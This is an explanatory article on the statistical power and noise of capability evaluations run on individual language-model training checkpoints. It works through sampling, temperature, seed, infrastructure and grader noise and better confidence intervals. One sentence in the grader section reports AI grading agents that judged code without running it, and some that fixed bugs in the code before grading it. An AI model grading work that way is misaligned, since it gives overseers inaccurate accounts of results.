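# Statistical Power of Capability Evaluations on Individual Training Checkpoints

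## What is measured when a training checkpoint is tested?

The statistical power of a capability evaluation is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size in what a model can do. Researchers in other sciences calculate the power of an experiment before they run it. Developers of language models have reason to do the same, because they test their models many times during training and act on scores from a limited number of questions.

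A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time, first so that the model predicts text better and later so that it does useful work. Each adjustment is a training step, and the whole sequence is a training run. At intervals, developers save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint (some companies write "snapshot"), which they can test as they would a finished model. They give it a set of questions, score each answer (usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong) and average the scores. A "question" may be a multiple-choice item or a task that takes hours, such as repairing software. Plotting each checkpoint's average score against its training step gives a training curve.

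A model's public name does not always identify a single checkpoint. In its GPT-5.6 system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI warns that the comparison scores for earlier models come from recent snapshots of those models and may differ slightly from the values it published before.

A checkpoint's average score on a test is easy to compute, but people usually want to know how well it would do on all questions of that kind. A developer who tests a checkpoint on some programming problems, for example, wants to know how well it programs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The aim is then to estimate the true score, which is the average the checkpoint would get over all questions of the intended kind, with unlimited answers to each. Anthropic's *A statistical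 approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, calls this population a "question universe" and describes the gap between the test average and the true score as the luck of the draw. The population is imaginary, and someone who cares only about the exact questions in the test could do without it.

### Forty tasks and a true score of 30%

Suppose a checkpoint truly solves 30% of tasks of some kind. Its developers draw 40 such tasks at random and let the model try each one once. The expected result is 12 solved tasks, but only about one test in seven gives exactly 12. If the developers could repeat the test many times, with 40 new tasks each time and the same checkpoint, chance alone would spread the results like this:

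| Tasks solved | Measured score | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 15% or less | 2.4% |
| 7 to 8 | 17.5% to 20% | 8.7% |
| 9 to 11 | 22.5% to 27.5% | 33.0% |
| 12 | 30% | 13.7% |
| 13 to 15 | 32.5% to 37.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 to 17 | 40% to 42.5% | 8.3% |
| 18 or more | 45% or more | 3.2% |

Nearly a quarter of the tests give a result ten points or more away from the true score. The spread here comes from chance in which tasks the developers drew and which answers the model gave. In a real run, the checkpoint's score also fluctuates temporarily from one training step to the next.

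The standard error is the typical gap between a measured score and the true score, about 7 percentage points in this example. Developers see only one row of the table, so they report a range around their result. A 95% confidence interval is calculated so that, over repeated testing, it contains the true score about 95% of the time. A team that saw 12 solved tasks would report roughly 16% to 44%. With 16 solved, it would report 25% to 55%, which also contains the true 30%. With only 6 solved, it would report about 4% to 26%, which misses the true score by chance.

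Suppose, generously, that the developers know the old checkpoint's true score was 30%, and that they will announce an improvement if the next checkpoint solves at least 18 of 40 tasks. If the new checkpoint is no better than the old one, it will still reach 18 about 3% of the time, which is the false alarm rate. If its true score has risen to 40%, a large gain by most standards, it will reach 18 only 31% of the time. This is the test's power against a ten-point gain, and the developers will miss the gain the other 69% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 16 tasks would raise the power to 56%, but it would also raise the false alarm rate to more than 11%.

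The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a test detects with a chosen power, by convention 80%. With the bar at 18 tasks, the true score has to climb from 30% to just over 50% before the developers have an 80% chance of noticing, so the minimum detectable effect is about 20 points. This assumes the old checkpoint's true score is known, but in practice that score is also measured. If it comes from a separate set of 40 tasks, the errors of both tests enter the comparison, and the minimum detectable effect grows to about 30 points (at the usual 5% rate of false alarms). With 400 tasks, a known starting score and the same 3% rate of false alarms as the 18-task bar, the minimum detectable effect would be about 6 points.

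Low power also makes the effects that a test does detect look larger than they are. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A survey of 100 people detects the preference more than 80% of the time, and a survey of 25 people only about 30% of the time. When the small survey does detect the preference, it tends to exaggerate it, because the result is statistically significant only if the sample happens to favor the preferred system by more than the population does. The same happens with the 40 tasks. A checkpoint with a true score of 40% triggers the announcement only when it scores 45% or more, and its average score in those cases is about 49%. The developers would report an average gain of about 19 points when the real gain was 10.

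Researchers were using underpowered tests well before anyone worried about checkpoints. Card and colleagues estimated that WNLI, a language-understanding test with 147 items, could reliably detect only improvements of more than about 5 points over the best model of the time. Among the papers they surveyed that claimed improvements on WNLI, the average reported gain was 1.7 points.

### What people ask of checkpoint scores

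People use checkpoint scores to learn whether the model has improved since the last test, whether it has crossed a level that calls for action, whether its ability has jumped, and which of two training recipes is better. A test that is good enough for one purpose may be useless for another.

Whether a model has improved is often the easiest question to settle, provided that enough training separates the two checkpoints, but the answer can miss a fault that only slows improvement. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes such a case in the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. After about a trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, its scores were still rising and its training loss, the usual measure of prediction error, looked healthy. But when the team compared it with saved checkpoints from SmolLM2, a predecessor with 1.7 billion parameters,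 the smaller model had done better at the same point in training. This led the team to discover that processors that each held part of the model had mistakenly started from identical random seeds. They fixed the bug and restarted the run. Comparing SmolLM3 with its own checkpoint from a week earlier would have shown improvement and missed the problem. The team needed enough precision to see that the model was improving too slowly, and in this case the shortfall was large enough to be clear. A false alarm would have wasted a lot of compute, because the debugging and restart took 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth of what the main run used.

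The precision needed for an action level depends on how close the true score is to that level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. On a multiple-choice virology test, Anthropic treats a score as notable if it matches the human experts' average of 0.221. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, so even a crude test would have shown that it exceeded this level. On two long virology tasks, the level is 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. A margin of 0.01 on a single task is very weak evidence of how the model would do on similar tasks. Anthropic's decision did not depend on that margin, because the company already applied the corresponding protections to earlier models as a precaution and weighed these scores alongside other evidence.

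The 40-task test is a poor basis for decisions that depend on the score. With an action level of 40%, the checkpoint whose true score is 30% would reach that level in more than one test in ten, and a checkpoint whose true score is 45% would miss it in about one in five. Which error is worse depends on what the action level guards against. A developer can move the level to make one error rarer, but this makes the other more common.

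A sudden jump is harder to establish than an improvement, because the claim is about timing as well as size. It requires precise scores on both sides of the jump, from checkpoints close enough together to show that the change was abrupt. If two checkpoints both have a true score of 30% and each is tested on its own 40 tasks, their measured scores will differ by ten points or more about two times in five. Scores vary even on larger tests. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints, so a one-point step between neighbouring checkpoints would hardly stand out.

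Choosing between training recipes usually requires the most precise measurements, since sensible recipes tend to produce similar models. Developers train small models on each recipe, compare their scores and hope that the ranking holds for the large model, which they can afford to train only once. To test how often it does, Heineman and colleagues trained models of 60 million to 750 million parameters on each of 25 collections of training text. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the small models' scores gave the same ranking as those of models with a billion parameters. The ratio of the spread between models' scores to the fluctuation between checkpoints accounted for about 63% of the variation in this agreement across benchmarks, while neither quantity predicted it well alone. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had steady scores that were too close together, while ARC Challenge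 had well-separated scores that fluctuated. The standard error therefore has to be small relative to the gap between the recipes, so no fixed value is good enough for every comparison. For a gap of around 3 points, Miller's worked example requires roughly 1,000 questions, under assumptions he describes as fictional but reasonable.

### Why the tests stay small

Real capability tests often have only about 40 tasks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists prices for agent benchmarks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. One reduced software-repair benchmark has 50 tasks and costs up to $1,600 per run. In another, which costs up to $510, the agent tries to reproduce the results of 45 scientific papers. PaperBench, in which agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 for one agent.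 Running it on ten checkpoints would cost about $95,000 and would still give each checkpoint only one try at 20 tasks. Time is also a constraint. A single pass through MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, takes 1,800 GPU-hours because each attempt runs for a full day.

More funding does not always make it possible to add questions to a test. Anthropic worked with three outside organisations on the two long virology tasks in its system card, and the model's score on a DNA-design test is based on ten pathogens. Questions like these need rare expertise to write and grade, and some are useful only while they stay unpublished, since a model may otherwise have seen the answers in training. In another of Anthropic's biology tests, the sample for each model was eight attempts at one design problem.

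Developers don't always report uncertainty, which makes small samples a bigger problem. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports success rates on CyBench, a suite of hacking challenges, of 0.43 for Grok 4 and 0.53 for the new model, without error bars or the number of challenges. The improvement may well be real. But if each score came from one attempt at a separate set of 40 tasks, two equally capable models would show a gap at least that large about 40% of the time.

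Even inexpensive questions face a different limit, because testing and training need the same processors and the same team's time. The Pythia project released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, 2,464 in all, and at that scale testing can cost more than the training did. LMMs Engine's *Asynchronous Checkpoint Evaluation During Training* describes a system that sends each new checkpoint to a separate server for testing, which lets training continue but doesn't reduce the computation that testing requires. MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, has about 14,000 questions, but for its small trial runs Hugging Face used only 1,000 questions from most benchmarks, accepting more noise in return for speed.

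*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes measuring how much benchmark scores varied over the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model. Afterwards, the developers replaced their 1,000-question subsets with full question sets wherever they had them. They also dropped BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between favouring "yes" and favouring "no", and more questions of the same kind would not have fixed this.

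## Where does the noise in a checkpoint's score come from?

In the 40-task example, the score depended on luck in the draw of tasks and in the model's answers. Both contribute to the same standard error, but developers reduce them by different means, so it helps to measure them separately.

### Question noise and answer noise

Imagine putting one question to a checkpoint an unlimited number of times. The checkpoint would answer correctly some fixed share of the time, which we can call x. It is 1 for a question the model always gets right, 0 for one it never gets right, and somewhere in between for many others. A single answer has a score s, which is either 1 or 0. The difference between s and x is the luck of that one answer, and for every question this luck averages out to zero. It is therefore uncorrelated with x, and the variances (squared standard deviations) of the two parts simply add.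 Statisticians call this the law of total variance, and Miller applies it to test scores:

variance of s = variance of x across questions + average of x(1 − x) across questions

If x is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, the question noise is the variance of x across questions. It is large when a test mixes questions the model finds easy with questions it finds hard, because the average score then depends heavily on which questions the developers drew. The answer noise is the average of x(1 − x). It is largest when the model gets many questions right about half the time, and it is zero if the model is consistently right or consistently wrong on each question. Adding the two, dividing by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average score.

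For right-or-wrong scores, the two terms always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the true score, because the average of x² appears in both with opposite signs. A true score of 30% gives a total of 0.21, which means a standard error of 7.2 points on 40 tasks tried once each. The split between question noise and answer noise can vary, though. A checkpoint that always solves 30% of tasks and never solves the others has only question noise, while one with a 30% chance on every task has only answer noise. Trying each task ten times leaves the first checkpoint's standard error at 7.2 points but lowers the second's to 2.3.

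Miller works through a case between these extremes, in which x is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The variance of x is then 1/12, and the average of x(1 − x) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so answer noise makes up two thirds of the variance. With K repeats, each question's score is an average of K answers. The answer noise shrinks to 1/(6K), while the question noise stays at 1/12. On a 40-question test this gives:

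| Repeats per question (K) | Variance compared with K = 1 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 7.9 points |
| 2 | 67% | 6.5 points |
| 4 | 50% | 5.6 points |
| 6 | 44% | 5.3 points |
| Unlimited | 33% | 4.6 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. Repeats can't reduce the standard error below 4.6 points, because the test has only 40 questions. Only adding questions can lower that limit. Repeats also don't count as extra questions. A team that asked 40 questions ten times each and treated the 400 answers as independent would calculate a standard error of 2.5 points, when the real one is 5.0.

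The even spread simplifies the arithmetic, but real tests have more very easy and very hard questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that a beta distribution with parameters μ and 1 − μ, which is U-shaped or lopsided, fits the spread of question difficulty well. Under that distribution, question noise and answer noise each make up half of the variance.

Experiments with coding agents roughly agree. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. The tasks were the same every time, so question noise could not cause differences between runs, yet each agent's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between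 runs. The formula above gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for that score on 500 tasks, so answer noise accounts for about half of the variance. Given five attempts, this agent would solve 53% of the tasks at least once and 16% every time.

### Lowering the temperature can backfire

Developers could try to remove answer noise by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, so in principle it gives the same answer every time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature because it can turn answer noise into question noise, which repeating each question cannot remove.

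On a true-or-false test where the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, temperature zero turns every question above 50% into a certain success and every question below 50% into a certain failure. This removes the answer noise but triples the variance of x, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is therefore exactly as noisy as before, and repeating it no longer reduces the noise. Temperature zero can also change the true score. If the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1 instead, it raises the true score from 67% to 75% and increases the question noise about fivefold.

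Wang measured this trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Answer noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

Temperature zero doesn't make an agent's answers repeatable. Rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the way servers group requests into batches can change the choice between two nearly equally likely tokens. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs of an agent often diverge within the first few percent of their text and then follow different strategies. Temperature zero did not reduce the spread between runs in any of their comparisons, and it increased the spread in some. In one setup it also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a team that used it to get a steadier training curve would be measuring a much weaker agent.

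Short tasks leave less room for small differences to grow. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested models on requests that require a structured tool call but no long chain of steps. When they repeated the test at temperature zero, between 0.7% and 2.7% of the items changed from right to wrong or back at least once.

### Training noise

Even the true score a checkpoint would get with unlimited questions and unlimited answers depends partly on when the developers happened to save it. Each training step adjusts the parameters to fit the latest batch of text, and some of those adjustments improve test performance only temporarily. Chance also affects the run as a whole, so a second run with the same recipe but different random starting parameters or a different text order would end at a somewhat different score.

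An early large measurement came from Meta. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models of 7 billion parameters that differed only in the random seed that set their starting parameters, and saved 21 checkpoints of each. They compared the spread between seeds with the 95% confidence interval for a single model, and found that the spread was generally well below the interval. This makes training noise look smaller than it is, since their figure for the interval is 1.96 standard errors and their figure for the spread is one standard deviation. Dividing the interval by 1.96 puts both on the same scale:

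| Test | Questions | Standard error of one model's score | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 3,610 | 0.5 points | 0.6 points |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 10,042 | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
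| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 14,042 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

On the small tests, the limited number of questions adds about twice as much noise as the seed. On some of the large tests, the seed adds more, because adding questions does little to reduce training noise. MMLU is a special case because these models still scored close to chance on it and barely improved during training.

Training ten models to measure a test's noise costs too much for most teams, so Heineman and colleagues looked for a cheaper measure. They trained 20 models with a billion parameters, ten with different starting parameters and ten with the training text in different orders, and tested about 3,200 checkpoints from these runs. For each test, they calculated how much scores varied across starting parameters, across text orders, and, on average, between neighbouring checkpoints over a whole run (after subtracting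 the overall improvement). They compared each of these with the standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores, which any team can calculate from a single run. The 1.7-point range on ARC Challenge was this kind of variation among a run's last checkpoints.

Across tests, the late movement accounted for 82% of the variation (R²) in the spread between starting parameters, 86% in the spread between text orders, and 95% in movement over the whole run. So if a test's scores vary a lot at the end of one run, they probably also vary a lot between runs. The same tests tend to be noisy on every measure, but the different kinds of noise may not be equal in size. Some of the correlation may also be an artefact, because Heineman and colleagues divided each standard deviation by the average score, which makes any test with very low scores look noisy on every measure.

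A few checkpoints give only a rough estimate of this noise. Heineman and colleagues used the noise across 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model as a reference. Estimates from five checkpoints usually differed from it by more than a fifth, while estimates from 20 were within a fifth at least 95% of the time on 34 of 39 benchmarks.

Larger models' scores tend to vary less between checkpoints, though not on every test. On Minerva MATH, a set of competition problems, the standard deviation of scores across the last 30 checkpoints fell from 25% of the average score for a model with 1 billion parameters to 4% for one with 32 billion. Much of that fall must come from the larger model's higher average score. On SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, the standard deviation stayed at a little over 1% of the average.

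### Is a smooth training curve good evidence?

Every point on a training curve normally comes from the same questions. If the developers happened to draw an easy set, every checkpoint's score is too high by a similar amount, and the curve looks as smooth as it would with a representative set. Wang therefore calls the training curve invalid in theory for judging whether a result is reliable. Suppose model A always gets the same 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and model B always gets the same 52 right. Repeating the test would produce two flat lines, two points apart. But with a fresh set of 100 questions, each score would typically move by about five points, so the gap is very weak evidence that B is better.

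Question noise is often much smaller when developers compare two checkpoints on the same questions, because the easy questions help both. In this paired comparison, they subtract one checkpoint's score from the other's on each question. The remaining question noise depends only on how much the checkpoints differ in which questions they tend to get wrong. Answer noise doesn't cancel, because the randomness in each checkpoint's answers is independent. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests and found that answer noise is usually larger than the remaining question noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half of that from answer noise.

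The ratio was lower still for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. On SWE-bench Verified, question noise was about one sixth of answer noise in standard errors, or about one thirty-sixth in variance. This makes sense because nearly the same tasks should be hard for models that share nearly all of their training. When answer noise dominates this much, most of the noise in the comparison is visible as scatter in the curves, and Wang accepts the curves as valid evidence of which run is better. The ratio would probably be higher for less closely related models, and at low temperatures question noise can dominate, as it did on CRUXEval.

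Heineman and colleagues have the opposite worry. They argue that many tests look precise by the usual question-based statistics even though their scores swing during training, and that only measurements across checkpoints reveal this. Their example is BoolQ, the yes-or-no test that the Olmo 3 developers dropped because of its swings between the two answers. Their paper appeared four months before Wang's and responded to earlier work, including Miller's paper and Wang's earlier project, EvalArena.

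An extreme hypothetical case shows why question-based statistics miss this. Suppose a yes-or-no test has 3,000 questions and "yes" is correct for 60% of them. A checkpoint that can't do the task and always says "yes" scores 60%. If the next checkpoint always says "no", it scores 40%. The standard error of each score is only 0.9 points, so the drop would be highly significant, although neither checkpoint can do the task. The standard error formula assumes that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next. This is true of sampled answers, but a change in the model's leaning towards "yes" affects every question at once, so it doesn't average out. Wang draws the same distinction in an appendix between answer seeds, which act on each question separately, and training seeds, which don't.

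Wang's own data also gives some support to Heineman and colleagues. Among pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, significant differences were more common than chance would produce on Natural Questions, and less common on HellaSwag. This fits the table above, where the spread between seeds exceeds the standard error on Natural Questions and is less than half of it on HellaSwag.

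I think most of the disagreement comes from asking different questions.

Wang treats a difference caused by a lucky seed as a real difference between two models, so a significance test that detects it is correct. Heineman and colleagues treat it as noise because they want to know which recipe will produce the better model next time.

Which noise matters therefore depends on what the developers want to conclude. Sometimes they care only about the questions in the test, as in Wang's examples of a driving test with published questions and a list of important unsolved problems. In those cases, the relevant noise is the scatter in the curve, and question noise is not an error.

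More often, evaluators care about all questions of the kind, and then question noise matters more for measuring a level than a change. On a 500-task test with a true score of 50% and an even split between question noise and answer noise, question noise alone has a standard error of 1.6 points. The whole curve could therefore easily be three points too high or too low without any visible sign. This matters a great deal for a checkpoint near an action level, but much less for the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints, because most of the shift is common to both. The larger risk in that comparison is that a real difference between the checkpoints disappears a few thousand steps later, as Heineman and colleagues describe.

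### Noise from the test environment and the grader

The computer an agent works on affects its score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands, under six different limits on computing resources. Infrastructure errors, such as the system stopping a program that briefly used too much memory, caused 5.8% of attempts to fail with the strictest limits and 0.5% with no limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

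The errors explain only part of this gap. Raising the limits to three times the recommended amount removed most errors but didn't clearly change the score, because most attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the agent could use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software libraries. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but did not measure this formally.

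Repeated attempts average out some of this noise. If a machine stops one attempt in twenty at random, the effect is part of answer noise, which repeats reduce. A memory limit applies to every attempt, so repeats don't reduce its effect. Keeping the limit the same for a whole training run makes the scores easier to compare, but it may still affect some checkpoints more than others. A model that learns to install large libraries partway through training could score lower under a tight limit even as it becomes more capable.

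Benchmark maintainers have started to adjust for this. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives agents eight hours per task, which the best models rarely use up. It also repairs 19 tasks, some of which had unreliable graders. Users can tell from the new version numbers whether earlier results need a complete rerun, only new grading, or neither. A team that switches versions during a training run may have to retest its earlier checkpoints.

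When a program does the grading, the verdicts are quite stable. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) took 1,929 recorded results from a coding agent that rewrites its own code and reran the grading tests on the same solutions. Only two results varied between identical reruns. Another 23 (1.2%) consistently differed from the original record, in some cases because the list of required tests had changed or because a test needed a web page that the new setup could not reach. Rebuilding the software environment changed 16 results (0.8%). The same version of the agent still came out best, but it led by 13 tasks out of 200, so this is weak evidence about close contests. The 23 results that differed from the record came from just four tasks. If four tasks out of 200 all changed in the same direction partway through a training run, every later score would shift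 by two percentage points.

Many tasks have no program that can check the answer, so developers use another language model to grade it. The grader's consistency depends partly on its instructions. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), a model graded code against lists of specific criteria, five times each. Its verdict varied on 2% of the criteria written by a strong model and 9% of those written by a weaker one. In *AgentLens* (2026), one coding agent's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale across five full repeats. Most of the variance came from whether the agent's work passed formal checks, and less came from the model grader's marks. The agent passed these checks every time in 15 of 32 test cases, never in one, and inconsistently in the other 16.

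Replacing the grader can shift scores far more than one grader's inconsistency does. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from a different model family ranked the agents in the same order but gave scores about 11.5 points higher. If a team switched graders during a training run, the curve would show a jump that had nothing to do with training. A grader can also be consistently wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes grading agents that judged code without running it, and some that fixed bugs in the code before grading it.

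Faulty tasks also cause errors of this constant kind. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks with 731 public problems. An automated review found 27% of the tasks broken, and a review by experienced engineers found 34%. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required details missing from the instructions, and others accepted incomplete solutions. A few months earlier, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, which was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions in training. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

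A broken task adds little noise in the statistical sense, since it tends to produce the same wrong result every time, but it can still hide progress. If overly strict tests make 20% of the tasks impossible to pass, a 10-point gain on the other tasks raises the overall score by only 8 points, and repeating the evaluation won't recover the missing two points.

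## What can one checkpoint's score establish on its own?

When a checkpoint solves 8 of 40 tasks, its pass rate is 20%, and its developers want to know how far the true score could be from that. The usual method needs only the pass rate p and the number of tasks n:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

For a score of 8 out of 40, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points and the interval runs from 7.6% to 32.4%. On tests that give partial credit, developers replace p(1 − p) with the variance of the scores across tasks. In its report on the Llama 3 models, Meta used the pass-rate formula for partial-credit scores too. Miller points out that this tends to make the intervals too wide.

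The factor 1.96 is used because about 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The central limit theorem implies that the average of many independent scores closely follows a bell curve, whatever the individual scores look like. Small capability tests often have too few tasks for this approximation to be accurate, and the tasks are often not independent.

### Few tasks, and pass rates near 0% or 100%

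A checkpoint that solves none of 40 tasks has a p of zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. That would mean the model could never solve such a task, which 40 failures don't prove. One success in 40 gives an interval from −2.3% to 7.3%, which includes impossible negative values. Published results can also have impossible ranges. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a score of 95.0% ± 9.8% on expert-level hacking tasks, measured by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which puts the upper end of the range at 104.8%.

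In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often the usual 95% interval misses the true pass rate by simulating tests for which they knew that rate. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0% to 100% and, for each, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Even with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

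Shorter tests do worse, largely because when the answers are all correct or all wrong, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which misses the true rate. If true rates are spread evenly, every number of correct answers is equally likely, so half of all three-question tests end with zero or three correct. The interval can therefore contain the true rate at most 50% of the time with three questions, and at most 82% with ten. Bootstrapping, which redraws a test's own results at random to see how much the average moves, has the same weakness, because redrawing from forty failures always gives forty failures.

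Those figures are averages over all true rates. The usual interval is particularly poor at low rates, which matter a lot in tests for dangerous capabilities. If a checkpoint's true rate is 5%, the interval from a 40-task test contains that rate only 87% of the time, and nearly all the misses occur when the checkpoint solves no tasks.

Better intervals take only a line or two of code. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, considers each possible true rate in turn and uses the standard error that a checkpoint with that rate would have. It keeps every rate that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the measured score. A checkpoint with a true rate of 8% would have a standard error of 4.3 points on 40 tasks, so a score of 20% would be 2.8 standard errors too high. Wilson therefore leaves 8% out, although the usual formula includes it. With z = 1.96, the result is:

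centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, uses the probability of each possible number of successes directly. It excludes a rate only if that rate would produce a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. This guarantees that the interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

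A Bayesian interval starts from an assumption about which pass rates are plausible, typically that all are equally likely, and updates it with the results. Under that typical assumption, S successes in n tasks give a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S, and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the starting assumption, the true rate lies inside the interval with 95% probability. People often read confidence intervals this way, but the 95% in a confidence interval is how often such intervals would contain the true rate over many repeated tests.

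| Tasks solved out of 40 | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 8.8% | 0.1% to 8.6% |
| 1 | −2.3% to 7.3% | 0.4% to 12.9% | 0.1% to 13.2% | 0.6% to 12.9% |
| 8 | 7.6% to 32.4% | 10.5% to 34.8% | 9.1% to 35.6% | 10.6% to 34.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval. The Bayesian interval was bound to do well in their main simulation, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they drew the rates from other distributions, it generally still did no worse than the usual formula. The Wilson interval also did well in the main simulation, without the Bayesian interval's advantage. For the checkpoint with a true rate of 5%, the Wilson interval from 40 tasks contains that rate 95% of the time.

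A team could narrow the Bayesian interval by starting from the previous checkpoint's score, but a real jump would then look smaller than it was. With thousands of questions, all of these methods give nearly the same answer. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't say exactly how many questions make the usual formula safe, because the number depends too much on the circumstances. If the AISI score came from a small test, with 19 successes in 20 tasks, the Wilson interval would be 76% to 99%.

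### Related questions and repeated answers

Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so each extra question about it adds less information than a question about a new passage would. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that allows for this:

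(clustered standard error)² = (usual standard error)² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every pair of different questions in the same group, counting each pair twice. The products roughly cancel if the questions in a group are unrelated, but if the model tends to get them right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

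Miller calculated the clustered and usual standard errors for Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems each given in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The number of questions needed for a given precision grows with the square of this ratio, so DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones, and MGSM's 2,500 about as much as 700.

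If every group has m questions and the scores within a group have a correlation of ρ, grouping multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this formula on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template produces many variants. Qiu tested a small maths model on sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of its score across tests was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so the share of intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

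Templates are an extreme case, with a correlation of about 0.74. Qiu found a typical correlation of only 0.037 between SWE-bench Verified tasks from the same code repository, but even this reduces the information a score provides when many tasks share a repository. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark.

Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of groups, because they estimate the variation between groups from the test itself. Qiu tried a closely related method that resamples whole repositories. Its 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time when the 40 tasks came from two repositories, and never when they all came from one. Estimating ρ from other results and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) worked better, bringing coverage on these concentrated tests back to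 between 93% and 98%. On SWE-bench Verified, the published results of ten other systems were enough to plan for a typical new one, and three were nearly as good. A team that tests many checkpoints already has such data, although ρ could change during training.

Repeated answers to one task also form a group. If a checkpoint's chances of success on different tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ρ is 1/3. Ten answers to each of 40 tasks then give as much precision as 100 tasks tried once, and more repeats could never raise that above 120. Calculating the standard error from the 40 task averages accounts for this grouping. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on 34 tasks from CVE-Bench, a set of real web vulnerabilities, with three attempts at each. Under the same assumption, those 102 attempts are as precise as about 61 tasks tried once.

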